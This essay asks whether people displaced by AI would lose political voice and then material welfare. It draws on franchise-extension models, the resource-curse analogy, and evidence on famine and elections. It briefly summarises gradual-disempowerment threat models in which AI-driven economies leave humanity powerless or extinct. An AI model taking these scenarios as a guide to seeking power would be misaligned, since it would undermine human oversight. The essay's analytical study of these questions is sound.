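# Would people displaced by AI suffer materially if they lost their political voice?

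## The argument and its terms

Governments in rich countries depend on ordinary people to do most of the work, pay much of the tax and, in large wars, fill the armies. Artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken that dependence. If machines do most jobs more cheaply than people can, employers and states will have little need for most people's work. Some writers on AI expect that people would then lose their influence over government, and that governments no longer answerable to them would stop paying for their schools, hospitals and incomes. The question is whether losing political influence would lead to that material loss.

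Informed people disagree on this question. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population, and that its social contract may stop working once that need goes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on companies run by AI systems, predicts that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and suggests that redistribution could favour those who lose their jobs. No country has yet automated most of its work, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from elections and famines, from groups that won or lost the vote, from states that depend on oil revenue, and from peoples whose rulers wanted neither their votes nor their labour.

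### The three steps

The pessimistic argument is a chain:

1. AI does most work more cheaply than people can, so employers and states no longer need most people's work.
2. People whose work nobody needs lose their political voice.
3. Those in power, who no longer have to answer to these people, stop providing for them.

Political voice means the ability to affect what a government does, through votes that count, organisation, protest and a free press. It is broader than the franchise, which means both the legal right to vote and the set of people who hold it. Economic leverage is the power people have because they could withhold work, taxes or military service that others need. Displaced people are those whose work employers and states no longer need because AI does it more cheaply. Step 2 is the claim that people cannot keep their political voice once they lose economic leverage, and step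 3 is the claim that they cannot keep provision once they lose their voice.

Either claim could be false while the other is true. Displaced people might keep the vote and use it. Even a dictator has a winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. If that coalition is broad or fears unrest, people without a vote might still receive food and medicine.

The question assumes step 1, which is open to dispute. Earlier machines displaced many workers without making human labour unnecessary. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and their descendants moved to factories and offices. Amodei doubts that displaced workers will be able to move to new jobs this time, mainly because AI covers so much of human thinking that it will already be doing similar jobs too. Korinek and Lockwood point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that advanced economies raise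 most of their revenue from labour income. If Amodei is right, the tax base may therefore shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

### Institutions that serve people because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) gave the argument its most general form in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They claim that economies, states and cultures have reliably served human interests only because they could not run without human participation. People exercise some of their control explicitly, as when they vote or choose what to buy. The rest arises because these systems depend on them. For example, a state funded by taxes on wages does better when wage earners are healthy and literate, whatever its rulers think of them.

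AI weakens both kinds of control without a machine revolt or a coup. Firms that keep human workers where machines are cheaper lose ground to firms that switch to machines. A state that draws its revenue mainly from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses of control to reinforce one another until nobody can reverse them.

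They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose their influence over the economy and the state but may live well, perhaps better than anyone does today. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the means to live. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts one version of the relative outcome as a catastrophe in its own right, in which humanity is numerous and prosperous but has no realistic way to regain its influence. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because human flourishing takes up a substantial share of the world's resources.

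Much of the argument depends on that premise. Most of their reasoning supports relative disempowerment. To conclude that people would go hungry, one must also assume that keeping them alive and well would remain expensive for whoever controls the resources, or that those in control would not pay even a small amount to do it.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes the economic part of the case. Davidson argues that wages may vanish, but the income from machines will still go to the people who own them, and if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few human hands and sees little reason to think that humanity as a whole would lose it. This is a serious objection to the extinction scenario, but it offers much less reassurance to someone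 with no shares and no job. That person would depend on the tax, and so on the continued goodwill of those who could repeal it. Davidson grants that only a small fraction of people own much capital and that states would lose their incentive to put citizens first. Political economists call this a commitment problem, in which people don't believe a promise because whoever makes it will later be free to break it.

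Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds a different gap in *Why do we need social singularity?*. In the gradual scenarios, every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without organised opposition. Jedlička thinks this implausible because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so the prospect of displacement could set off mass mobilisation long before displacement is complete. The industrial revolution offers some support. According to the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the upheaval raised the threat of socialist revolution, and advanced economies built unemployment insurance, pensions and public health care to prevent it. But the workers who made that threat also ran the factories, so the episode is good evidence that people fight back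 but weaker evidence that they would win if their strikes no longer disrupted production.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by analogy with oil. They first imagine an AI system that does any junior employee's task 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year. In their scenario, most companies stop hiring junior staff rather than dismiss everyone at once. The companies then wait for a recession or a bad quarter to justify layoffs, and repeat the process one level higher with each new generation of AI. Regulation, unions and sceptical managers can slow this down, but Drago and Laine expect competition to keep it going.

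Drago and Laine then give two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people: people bring in a return, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, through elections or revolt. AI removes the return directly. A finance ministry that once saw a school as an investment in future taxpayers now sees only a cost. In their argument, step 1 can therefore lead to step 3 without step 2. Some provision could disappear while everyone still has the vote, because it no longer brings in a return. Voters would then have to use political pressure to get what governments used to supply partly out of self-interest.

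The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with mixed economies. Many of these are rentier states, which live mainly on resource income rather than taxes on their people's work. Drago and Laine suggest watching the public accounts for the same pattern. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while by their figures oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies grow to shares like oil's, they would take that as a sign of the curse. They expect the AI version to be worse because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI need not. An oil state also still needs people to staff its army and offices, and AI could do that work.

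The analogy has spread quickly and become less accurate. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) combines it with the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim about Oman is inconsistent with evidence quoted by Drago and Laine, which shows that child deaths there fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. They accept that some oil states provide generously, and that great abundance might leave powerless people alive and comfortable. But they doubt that such comfort would last, and their remedies, which include spreading control of AI widely, aim to keep people from having to rely on it.

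### Votes and needed work: four cases

Leverage and voice usually rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which of them keeps people fed. They have occasionally diverged in the past.

| Had votes? | Did others need their work? | Historical group | What the case helps to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Black southerners in the United States after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 | Step 3: what people gain when votes are added to needed work |
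| No | Yes | Black southerners after their states took the vote from them in the late 19th century | Step 3: what people lose with the vote while employers still want their work |
| Yes | Less than elsewhere | Norwegians since the discovery of oil | Step 2: whether voice survives when the state relies less on taxing work |
| No | Little or not at all | Indigenous peoples in settler colonies | The end of the chain: how people fare with neither |

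The two southern cases are the best to compare because they concern the same population in the same region. Suresh Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, studied what followed when southern states imposed poll taxes (fees required to vote) and literacy tests, which kept Black citizens from voting. The economic historian Gavin Wright studied the period after 1965, when Black southerners regained the vote and surveys found more paved roads and street lights in Black neighbourhoods and more Black police officers and firefighters. In both periods employers wanted Black southerners' labour, which gave these workers some leverage. The cases are therefore good evidence of what votes do for people with some leverage, but they don't show whether votes would help people who have none.

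Norway fits its row badly because its people still hold ordinary jobs and pay ordinary taxes, and it had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades before the oil came. Retired people are perhaps a closer match, since they vote in large numbers and no employer needs them. But they earned their pensions by working, and today's workers have a stake in those pensions because they expect to grow old too. No sizeable population has ever held full voting rights while its work was worth nothing to anyone, so there is no precedent for the position in which displaced people in a democracy would begin.

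The bottom row comes from Carvalho, who regards the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism as the closest precedent for the worst outcome of AI. Carvalho treats that outcome as a tail risk, not a forecast. The comparison holds where settlers wanted land and had little use for the inhabitants' labour. But conquest and epidemics also caused many of the deaths, and the victims had never been citizens of the states that dispossessed them. People displaced by AI would start with legal rights and with relatives and neighbours among those who govern.

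### What counts as material welfare

Material welfare covers income, food, health, schooling and survival. People receive some of it as money and some as public goods, which are services such as sanitation, schools and famine relief that reach people generally and not only a ruler's chosen supporters. The level of government help alone can mislead, since a government may look generous in a good year and do nothing in a bad one. Responsiveness, meaning how much help rises when need rises, is often a better measure.

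The definition of material harm excludes status, meaning and freedom. These may matter more than income to many people, but they raise a separate dispute. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of optimists and pessimists about AI, finds the two sides weighing productivity and freedom from work against the loss of identity and purpose. That disagreement is about values, and counting deaths or school places could not settle it. Amodei likewise treats human purpose separately from the economic questions. The definition also has to exclude the loss of influence itself, because otherwise step 3 would be true by definition and could not be tested.

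### How researchers look for cause and effect

A place that extends the vote and then sees fewer children die has not thereby shown that votes save children. Medicine may have improved everywhere in the same years. Difference-in-differences, a design that compares the change in places affected by a reform with the change in places that were not, tries to remove such shared trends:

*effect = (change where the reform happened) − (change where it did not)*

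*Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts a well-known example, David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in both states in February and November of that year. They assumed that, without the rise, employment in New Jersey would have changed as it did in Pennsylvania.

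The conclusion depends on that last step, which assumes parallel trends. This means that without the reform, both places would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can check whether the two moved together before the reform, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without it. Another new law or a local boom at the same time would spoil the comparison.

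*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) stresses that the unit of measurement can also change the answer. In an invented example, child deaths fall from 200 to 160 per thousand where women gain the vote and from 100 to 80 where they do not. The estimated effect of the reform is 20 fewer deaths per thousand if we compare the absolute declines, but zero if we compare the percentage declines, because deaths fell by a fifth in both places.

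Naidu paired adjacent counties on opposite sides of a state line, where the voting rules differed. Neighbouring counties tend to share soil, crops and local markets, so a gap between their schools is easier to attribute to the voting rules than a gap between Texas and Virginia would be. But other laws also differ across a state line, and families can move across it. If the parents who care most about schooling leave a county, its schools may decline partly because those parents have gone. Results from border counties may also not apply well to the interior of a state.

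Cross-country correlation shows only whether two things, such as elections and low child mortality, go together across many nations. It covers far more of the world than a study of any single reform, and it is often the only way to study something as large as a country's dependence on oil, but it is the weakest evidence about causes. Moritz von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, quotes the political scientist Carles Boix, who calls the link between democracy and economic development the strongest empirical generalisation in comparative politics. Von Knebel then notes that the direction of cause is still unclear. Either may cause the other, or some older feature of a country may cause both. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as income or region, but not for those they have not measured.

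## How losing work could cost people their political voice

### What AI has done to work so far

As of late 2026, most early signs of displacement come from the United States. The labour market there has clearly changed, but how much of the change AI caused is much less clear.

The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this estimate from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly cut hiring rather than laid off staff, which matches the first stage of Drago and Laine's scenario. But the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the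 pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

Workers' share of business income has also fallen, from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), so most of the fall came before companies had generative AI. On a broader measure, wages and benefits made up 49.6% of all US income in the third quarter of 2026. A smaller share need not mean lower pay, because profits can grow faster than wages (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

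Two studies try to isolate AI's effect on employment. The first, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations, even after the researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady, and pay changed much less than hiring did.

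*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found nearly the reverse. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the most exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The two studies may disagree about jobs because an average for a whole occupation can hide losses among its youngest workers.

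Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). That seems a fair reading. Young people are finding it harder to get started in some office jobs, but the workforce as a whole has not lost its economic leverage.

### Why elites gave poor people the vote

In the early 19th century a small, rich minority controlled most European parliaments. Over the next hundred years these parliaments gave the vote to people who were likely to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as the solution to a commitment problem.

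In their model, poor people can overthrow the rich only at certain moments, such as after a lost war or in a slump. The rich can offer them money at such a moment, but the poor know that the rich will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because the poor majority can then set taxes in quiet years too.

Poor people gain from revolt when

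*μʰ × H / λ > hᵖ*

Here *λ* is the fraction of the population that is poor, *hᵖ* is what each poor person owns in skills, tools and land, and *H* is the average holding across the whole population. Income is proportional to these holdings. Revolt destroys part of the economy, and *μʰ* is the fraction that survives if people revolt at a favourable moment. At other moments nothing would survive, so nobody revolts. Multiplying both sides by *λ/H* shows that the poor gain from revolt when the fraction of the economy that survives is larger than their current share of income.

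Suppose a community has 80 poor people who earn $10,000 a year each and 20 rich people who earn $60,000 each. Total income is $2 million, of which the poor receive 40%. If half the economy would survive a revolt, the poor would share $1 million a year, or $12,500 each. They would gain by revolting unless the rich offered them something better.

Suppose the rich can tax incomes at up to 40%, because at higher rates people would move their assets into activities the state cannot tax. If the rich tax at that rate and share the proceeds equally, each poor person keeps $6,000 of their $10,000 earnings and receives $8,000, or $14,000 in total. While this lasts, the poor are better off than if they revolted. But the rich pay only in years when revolt is a threat, and in other years the poor go back to $10,000.

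To compare the options, Acemoglu and Robinson add up income over all future years and count each year for a little less than the one before. If *β* is the weight on next year's income and *q* is the chance that any given year is dangerous, the most that handouts can be worth to a poor person in a dangerous year is

*(14,000 − β × (1 − q) × 4,000) / (1 − β)*

The handout adds $4,000 in a dangerous year. With *β* at 0.9 and danger in one year out of ten, handouts are worth $107,600. Revolt is worth $125,000, so the poor reject the offer. The vote is worth $140,000, because the poor can then set the 40% tax every year. That tax costs each rich person $16,000 a year, but in the model they would lose everything in a revolution.

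In the model, if danger returned in three years out of four, handouts would be worth $131,000 and the rich could keep the peace without giving up power. Well-organised workers may therefore win welfare without gaining control of the government. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and an early welfare state but became a democracy only in 1919.

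The line between the two outcomes is less sharp than this suggests. People who expect to gain the vote in the next crisis may accept less in this one, which lets the rich delay granting it. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) corrects the original paper, so the paper's exact threshold deserves less weight than its reasoning.

Acemoglu and Robinson draw their historical evidence from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first reform bill in 1831, said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 came a year before Britain's second large extension of the vote. Sweden's conservatives accepted reform in November 1918, amid revolution in Russia and Germany and mass protests at home. Acemoglu and Robinson also test the idea that politicians extended the vote to win the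 support of new voters, and note that Britain's Conservatives lost the election immediately after their own reform of 1867.

This is good evidence that fear of unrest affected the timing of reform in these four countries, but it doesn't show how much that fear mattered elsewhere. Von Knebel doubts that fear was the main cause, because countries where more civilians own guns are not noticeably more democratic. That is a weak test of the theory, since strikes and crowds worried 19th-century governments at least as much as private guns did. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves make an exception for British women, who they think won the vote mainly because social attitudes changed. If so, a group can gain political rights without being able to threaten a revolution.

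### How automation would change the bargain

AI could affect whether poor people revolt in two opposite ways. Automated policing and surveillance would make a revolt less likely to succeed, but automated work would lower poor people's earnings, so they would have less to lose by revolting.

In the original model every revolt succeeds. Policing can make a revolt fail, so here *μʰ* is the share of the economy that rebels can expect to get, counting a failed revolt as zero. A 35% expected share could then mean a 70% chance of winning half the economy. The table applies this to the same 100 people. In the last two rows, AI has doubled total income to $4 million, while each poor person's income has fallen to $2,000.

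| Situation | Poor person's income now | Share of the economy rebels can expect | Expected income from revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $10,000 | 50% | $12,500 | Yes |
| Automated policing only | $10,000 | 35% | $8,750 | No |
| Automated policing and work | $2,000 | 35% | $17,500 | Yes |
| Automated work and near-total policing | $2,000 | 3% | $1,500 | No |

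In this model, moderately better policing is enough to remove the threat of revolt when most people have jobs to lose, but not when they are poor in a rich economy. The rich would then be safe only if revolt were almost hopeless, giving the poor an expected share of income below 4%. Displacement alone therefore makes people more dangerous to their rulers, and the pessimistic argument holds only if repression improves faster than poor people's share of income falls.

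Governments have relied on soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines might not refuse. An AI economy may also be harder to seize than a factory or a farm if its owners can switch off the data centres or run them from abroad. The model also leaves out how hard it is to get people to act together, and surveillance might matter most by making this harder.

Automation's effect on strikes is simpler, although the model leaves them out. People without jobs cannot strike, and a strike by those still working stops less output. Suppose that before automation, a three-month general strike would stop 80% of output. The 20 rich people would lose $240,000 between them, so they would pay up to $3,000 per poor person to prevent it. Each striker would lose slightly less than that, $2,500 in wages, so the threat is just about believable. If machines can keep 95% of output going,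 the rich would lose only $15,000 and would pay less than $190 per poor person to prevent the strike.

Automation takes away the threat of a strike before the threat of revolution. Strikes give workers a much milder way to bargain than revolution, and governments can respond with modest concessions. Without strikes, displaced people would have to rely on votes, protest or violence.

### Taxes and armies

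Governments have also needed ordinary people's money. Taxpayers can hide income or refuse to pay, so a government that taxes widely has a reason to seek their consent. According to von Knebel, rulers who raised taxes to pay for wars faced demands for the vote in return. Prussia's election law explicitly tied voting power to taxes. From 1849 to 1918, it sorted voters into three classes that each paid a third of the taxes and had equal weight, so a few rich men could outvote thousands of poor ones.

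If voting power depended on how much tax people paid, those displaced by AI would have almost no influence. Modern democracies give a person who pays no income tax the same vote as a millionaire. But those who pay most of the tax might still have more influence over how the government spends it, particularly if a handful of AI companies could threaten to move their profits elsewhere.

The argument from armies is similar. Rulers who needed millions of soldiers had to offer them something, and political rights were one option. The studies that von Knebel reviews show that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. This timing fits the argument, but it also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account, because wars bring economic collapse and mutiny too. Sweden stayed out of the First World War and still became a democracy at the end of it, which looks more like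 a response to fear of revolution than a reward for soldiers.

Military service may have helped people win the vote, but they have not had to keep serving to keep it. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that men old enough for the Vietnam draft were old enough to vote. It ended the draft in 1973 and left the voting age at 18. This is some of the better evidence against the idea that rights disappear once the need that produced them is gone. However, employers still wanted young Americans' labor, so young people had lost only one source of leverage.

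### Forecasts of democracy under automation

Few researchers have asked directly whether democracy would survive if AI did most of the work. Those who have are worried, but some state their conclusions more confidently than others.

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, argue that inequality gives rich people more influence over politics and makes everyone else more discontented. Both effects weaken democracy, which then does less to reduce inequality and is weakened further. A sudden wave of job losses could speed up this loop and leave ordinary citizens with a much weaker voice. They call the danger "grave", but they write that the loop "may" occur and that governments can still prevent it. Because their argument doesn't require human work to become worthless, it could apply to a much milder form of AI than the one in the pessimistic chain.

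The most systematic treatment is von Knebel's. It starts from the fact that democracy has been rare in the history of states, then takes the main explanations for its recent success and asks whether each would still hold under automation. Three concern how democracy arose:

- Economic growth often came with greater equality, so the rich had less to fear from majority rule. AI should bring growth, but it may also concentrate wealth among the owners of computing power and data.
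- Governments needed soldiers and feared revolt. Drones and surveillance reduce both pressures, although cheap autonomous weapons could also give rebels new ways to fight.
- Employers needed educated workers. AI companies still compete fiercely for talent, but they need only a small number of people.

The other explanations concern why democracies, once established, did better than their rivals. Researchers disagree about whether democracies are more inventive, and von Knebel sees little reason to expect an advantage once AI does most of the inventing. Democracies' record of winning wars may be partly due to motivated soldiers, who would matter less in an automated army. Dictatorships have also handled information badly, as Soviet planners did. Von Knebel thinks this is the democratic advantage that AI is most likely to remove, because a central government could use AI to process far more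 data.

Von Knebel concludes that automation is a real threat to democracy and sees two likely routes to dictatorship, through inequality and through automated armies. The paper reviews other people's studies and gives no probability. Von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data. The long record of dictatorship may also be a poor guide, since almost all of it comes from poor farming societies with little schooling and no mass parties.

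Political scientists are more cautious in *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint posted with the American Political Science Association. They show that forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely, and that many people fear for their own jobs while a majority seems optimistic about AI overall. They are more definite that AI's need for computing power has concentrated investment, which gives technology companies a stronger interest in controlling the bodies that regulate them. They conclude that AI "may strain democracy" unless governments gradually adopt new policies.

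These works agree on the direction of the risk, but they draw on much of the same theory and history, and von Knebel cites Bell and Korinek. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had tested the claim on separate data. They give good reasons to take step 2 seriously, but they don't show whether it is likely in any particular country.

### Losing the vote and losing its effect

People who lose their jobs keep the right to vote, which students and pensioners also have. A government would have to change the law, and in many countries the constitution, to take that right away from displaced people. Courts could block the change, and parties that depend on those voters would fight it. If most adults were displaced, they would also make up most of the electorate.

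Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. They argue that people are harder to exclude once they have voting rights and parties of their own. Because of this assumption, the model explains how people without the vote might win it, but can't be used to predict whether they would keep it after losing their leverage.

Governments have sometimes taken the vote back after granting it. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, and in 1850 a new law took it away from 2.8 million of them. Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. That democracy was only two years old, and older, richer ones have more protection. But Von Knebel cites research by Boese and colleagues (2021), who found that although economic development makes democratic decline less likely to begin, it does not help to stop a decline that has begun. Only about a fifth of democracies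 that started to decline avoided collapse.

People could also mobilise before displacement is complete, as Jedlička argues, and vote while employers still need them. Some already have. According to Reuters, a backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure helped decide the US midterm elections of November 2026.

A more likely danger in an old democracy is that people keep the vote but it stops making much difference. Acemoglu and Robinson's model shows one way this could happen. In the community of 100 people, the vote raised a poor person's income by $4,000 because the majority could tax at 40%. If the rich could move their assets out of reach whenever the tax rose above 5%, the same vote would add only $500, even though nobody had broken an election law. In the automated version of that community, a 5% tax would still raise a poor person's income from $2,000 to $3,900, so even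 a weakened vote could be worth having if the economy were rich enough.

Money can weaken the vote in other ways, for example when companies write the rules that govern them or when every party depends on the same donors. Voters may then change the government without changing what it does. Imperial Germany was an extreme case. After 1870 every man over 25 could vote, but the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside. A better test for such a loss than turnout figures or electoral rolls, which would not reveal it, is whether governments still change their policies and spending when voters want them to.

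## How elections push governments to prevent famine

Famine is a good test of whether votes keep people alive, because governments can nearly always prevent famine deaths and starving people have little to offer a government except their votes. Farm labourers in a drought resemble people displaced by AI, since farmers don't need workers when the crop has failed. The resemblance lasts only until the rain returns and farmers hire again. But if elected governments feed labourers during droughts and dictators let them starve, votes are probably protecting people while their economic leverage is weak.

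### Sen's claim

Early writers on famine mostly blamed food shortages. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they lose the means to get food, which can happen while the shops are full. Wages may fall, or the price of rice may rise faster than pay. Sen used famines in Bengal, Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh as examples (Rubin 2009, *The Niger Famine*). He found no substantial fall in the average food supply in any of them, although other researchers dispute some of the figures. If Sen is right, people displaced by AI could go hungry in a country with more than enough food, because they would have no wages to buy it.

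Sen's best-known claim is that there has never been a famine "in a functioning multiparty democracy". This could be true even if elected politicians were no kinder than dictators, because they have more to lose. Rulers hardly ever go hungry themselves, so a famine does a dictator little personal harm, but an elected government may lose office over one. Opposition parties gain by exposing its failures. A free press tells ministers where people are starving and tells voters what ministers have done about it. In Sen's words, democracy and an uncensored press "spread the penalties of famine from the destitute to those in authority". *Democracies and Famines* stresses another part of Sen's argument, that critics can attack a policy before it does any damage.

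The main evidence came from India. About 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. China had neither competitive elections nor a free press, and between 16.5 and 29.5 million people died in its famine of 1958 to 1961. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) points out in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* that Mao Zedong later conceded that leaders without democracy do not understand what is happening "down below". The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of elections. Independence changed much else in India, and China's rulers helped cause their famine with the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to transform the economy.

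### Why Sen did not extend the claim to chronic hunger

Sen argued that democracy prevents famine, not that it ends chronic hunger. A famine is sudden and visible, so newspapers report it and voters know whom to blame. Chronic hunger changes little from year to year, which gives journalists little to report. Ending it also takes far more money and skill than ending a famine. When Myhrvold-Hanssen wrote, India had held free elections for half a century, yet 53% of its children under five were malnourished.

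Sen's mechanism protects people best against a sudden collapse, which may not be the main danger displaced people would face. In Drago and Laine's scenario, companies stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone, so incomes would fall slowly. Governments could let support fall slowly too. If a government cut the real value of a benefit by 2% a year, it would be a third lower after 20 years, but no single year's cut would cause the kind of visible suffering that brings down ministers.

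Voters can sometimes win lasting improvements too. The southern Indian state of Kerala was among the country's poorest, but in 1981 its women had a life expectancy of 67.6 years, compared with 52.1 for Indian women overall. Myhrvold-Hanssen credits the land reform and schooling introduced by an elected left-wing coalition. In Kerala, 71% of women were also literate, compared with 26% nationally, so its voters were better able to follow what the government did. Other Indian states held the same kind of elections without matching these results, which suggests that reducing chronic deprivation depends more on organised and informed voters than on elections themselves.

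### A model of politicians who want to be re-elected

*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) turned Sen's reasoning into a model. In the model, a disaster strikes, the politician in office decides how much to help, and an election follows. Altruistic politicians always help as much as they can, selfish ones never help, and opportunists help only if it improves their chance of re-election.

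Voters cannot see which type of politician they have, but they can tell that one who helps is not selfish. Suppose 20% of politicians are altruists, 20% are selfish and 60% are opportunists. A politician who has helped then has a 25% chance of being an altruist, compared with 20% for an untried challenger. This gives vulnerable people a reason to re-elect politicians who help, which in turn gives opportunists a reason to help.

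A fraction *γ* of the population is vulnerable to disaster, and a fraction *σ* of these people turn out to vote. Vulnerable people who learn that the incumbent made an effort vote for the incumbent. In the model, those who hear nothing stay at home. Everyone else votes on other issues, and the share of them who back the incumbent, *v*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *2b − a*, with an average of *b*. If a fraction *s* of vulnerable people learn of the effort, the incumbent wins when

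*γσs + (1 − γ)v > 1/2*

The range of *v* has width *2(b − a)*. Dividing by that width shows how much extra votes from vulnerable people raise the chance of winning. An opportunist keeps adding effort until the last unit costs as much as the votes it brings in are worth. If *Ω* is the value of holding office, that point comes when

*γσ / [2(b − a)(1 − γ)] × [n × pₑ + (1 − n) × qₑ] × Ω = 1*

Here *n* is the share of vulnerable people whom the disaster hits, and *pₑ* is how much a little more government effort raises the chance that these needy people learn of that effort. *qₑ* is the same measure for the other vulnerable people. Needy people can see for themselves whether help has come, while the others depend on the press to find out.

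To get numbers, suppose that every vulnerable person learns of effort *e* with probability *m√e*, where *m* is the reach of the press. The best level of effort for an opportunist is then

*e = (γσmΩ / [4(b − a)(1 − γ)])²*

In this example, 40% of the population is vulnerable (*γ* = 0.4), *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.7 and the value of office is *Ω* = 2. Effort is measured in the same units as the value of office, so a politician who exerts an effort of 0.25 gives up the equivalent of an eighth of that value.

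| Turnout of vulnerable people (*σ*) | Reach of the press (*m*) | Opportunist's effort | Chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 42% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 23% |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 23% |
| 0% | 0.5 | 0 | 17% |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 17% |

If vulnerable people do not vote, opportunists do nothing and only altruists help. The same happens in this example if people vote but hear no news, because effort depends on turnout multiplied by the strength of the press. Halving either one cuts effort by three quarters. That exact proportion comes from the assumption about how news spreads, but higher turnout and a stronger press also raise effort in the general model.

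A larger vulnerable group also gets more help, but only if its members vote. If the vulnerable share rises from 40% to 45%, effort rises from 0.25 to about 0.38. Displacement by AI would enlarge the vulnerable group, so in this model it would increase the pressure on politicians as long as displaced people could vote. But the model assumes that less than half of the population is vulnerable, so it does not cover a country where AI has displaced most people.

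An election must also be competitive to motivate an opportunist. If the incumbent's support among other voters never fell below 85%, an opportunist would be certain to win and would make no effort. An incumbent who is certain to lose has no reason to try either. Consistent with this, Besley and Burgess cite earlier research showing that American governors respond less to natural disasters when the law bars them from running again.

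The equation does not include the value of vulnerable people's work or the taxes they pay. Politicians in the model want votes, and a vote from someone with no job is worth as much to them as any other. This is the best theoretical case that displaced people could keep what they need by voting, but the model leaves out the ways money can weaken a vote.

### The test in Indian states

Besley and Burgess tested the model with records from India's 16 main states from 1958 to 1992. Elected state governments distribute grain through ration shops and pay for relief after floods and other disasters. Besley and Burgess asked whether the same shock brought more help where more people read newspapers, more people voted or the parties were more evenly matched. They controlled for trends shared across states. They also compared changes within each state, so permanent differences between states cannot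 explain the results.

| Condition | More grain distributed after a poor harvest? | More relief spending after flood damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher newspaper circulation | Yes | Yes |
| Higher turnout at the previous election | Not statistically clear | Yes |
| More evenly matched parties | Yes | Weak evidence |
| Election year or the year before | No | No |

A 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in public food distribution in states with median newspaper circulation, and a 2.28% rise in states at the 75th percentile. State governments also distributed about 15% more food in election years and the years before them, whether or not the harvest had failed, which looks more like buying votes than responding to need.

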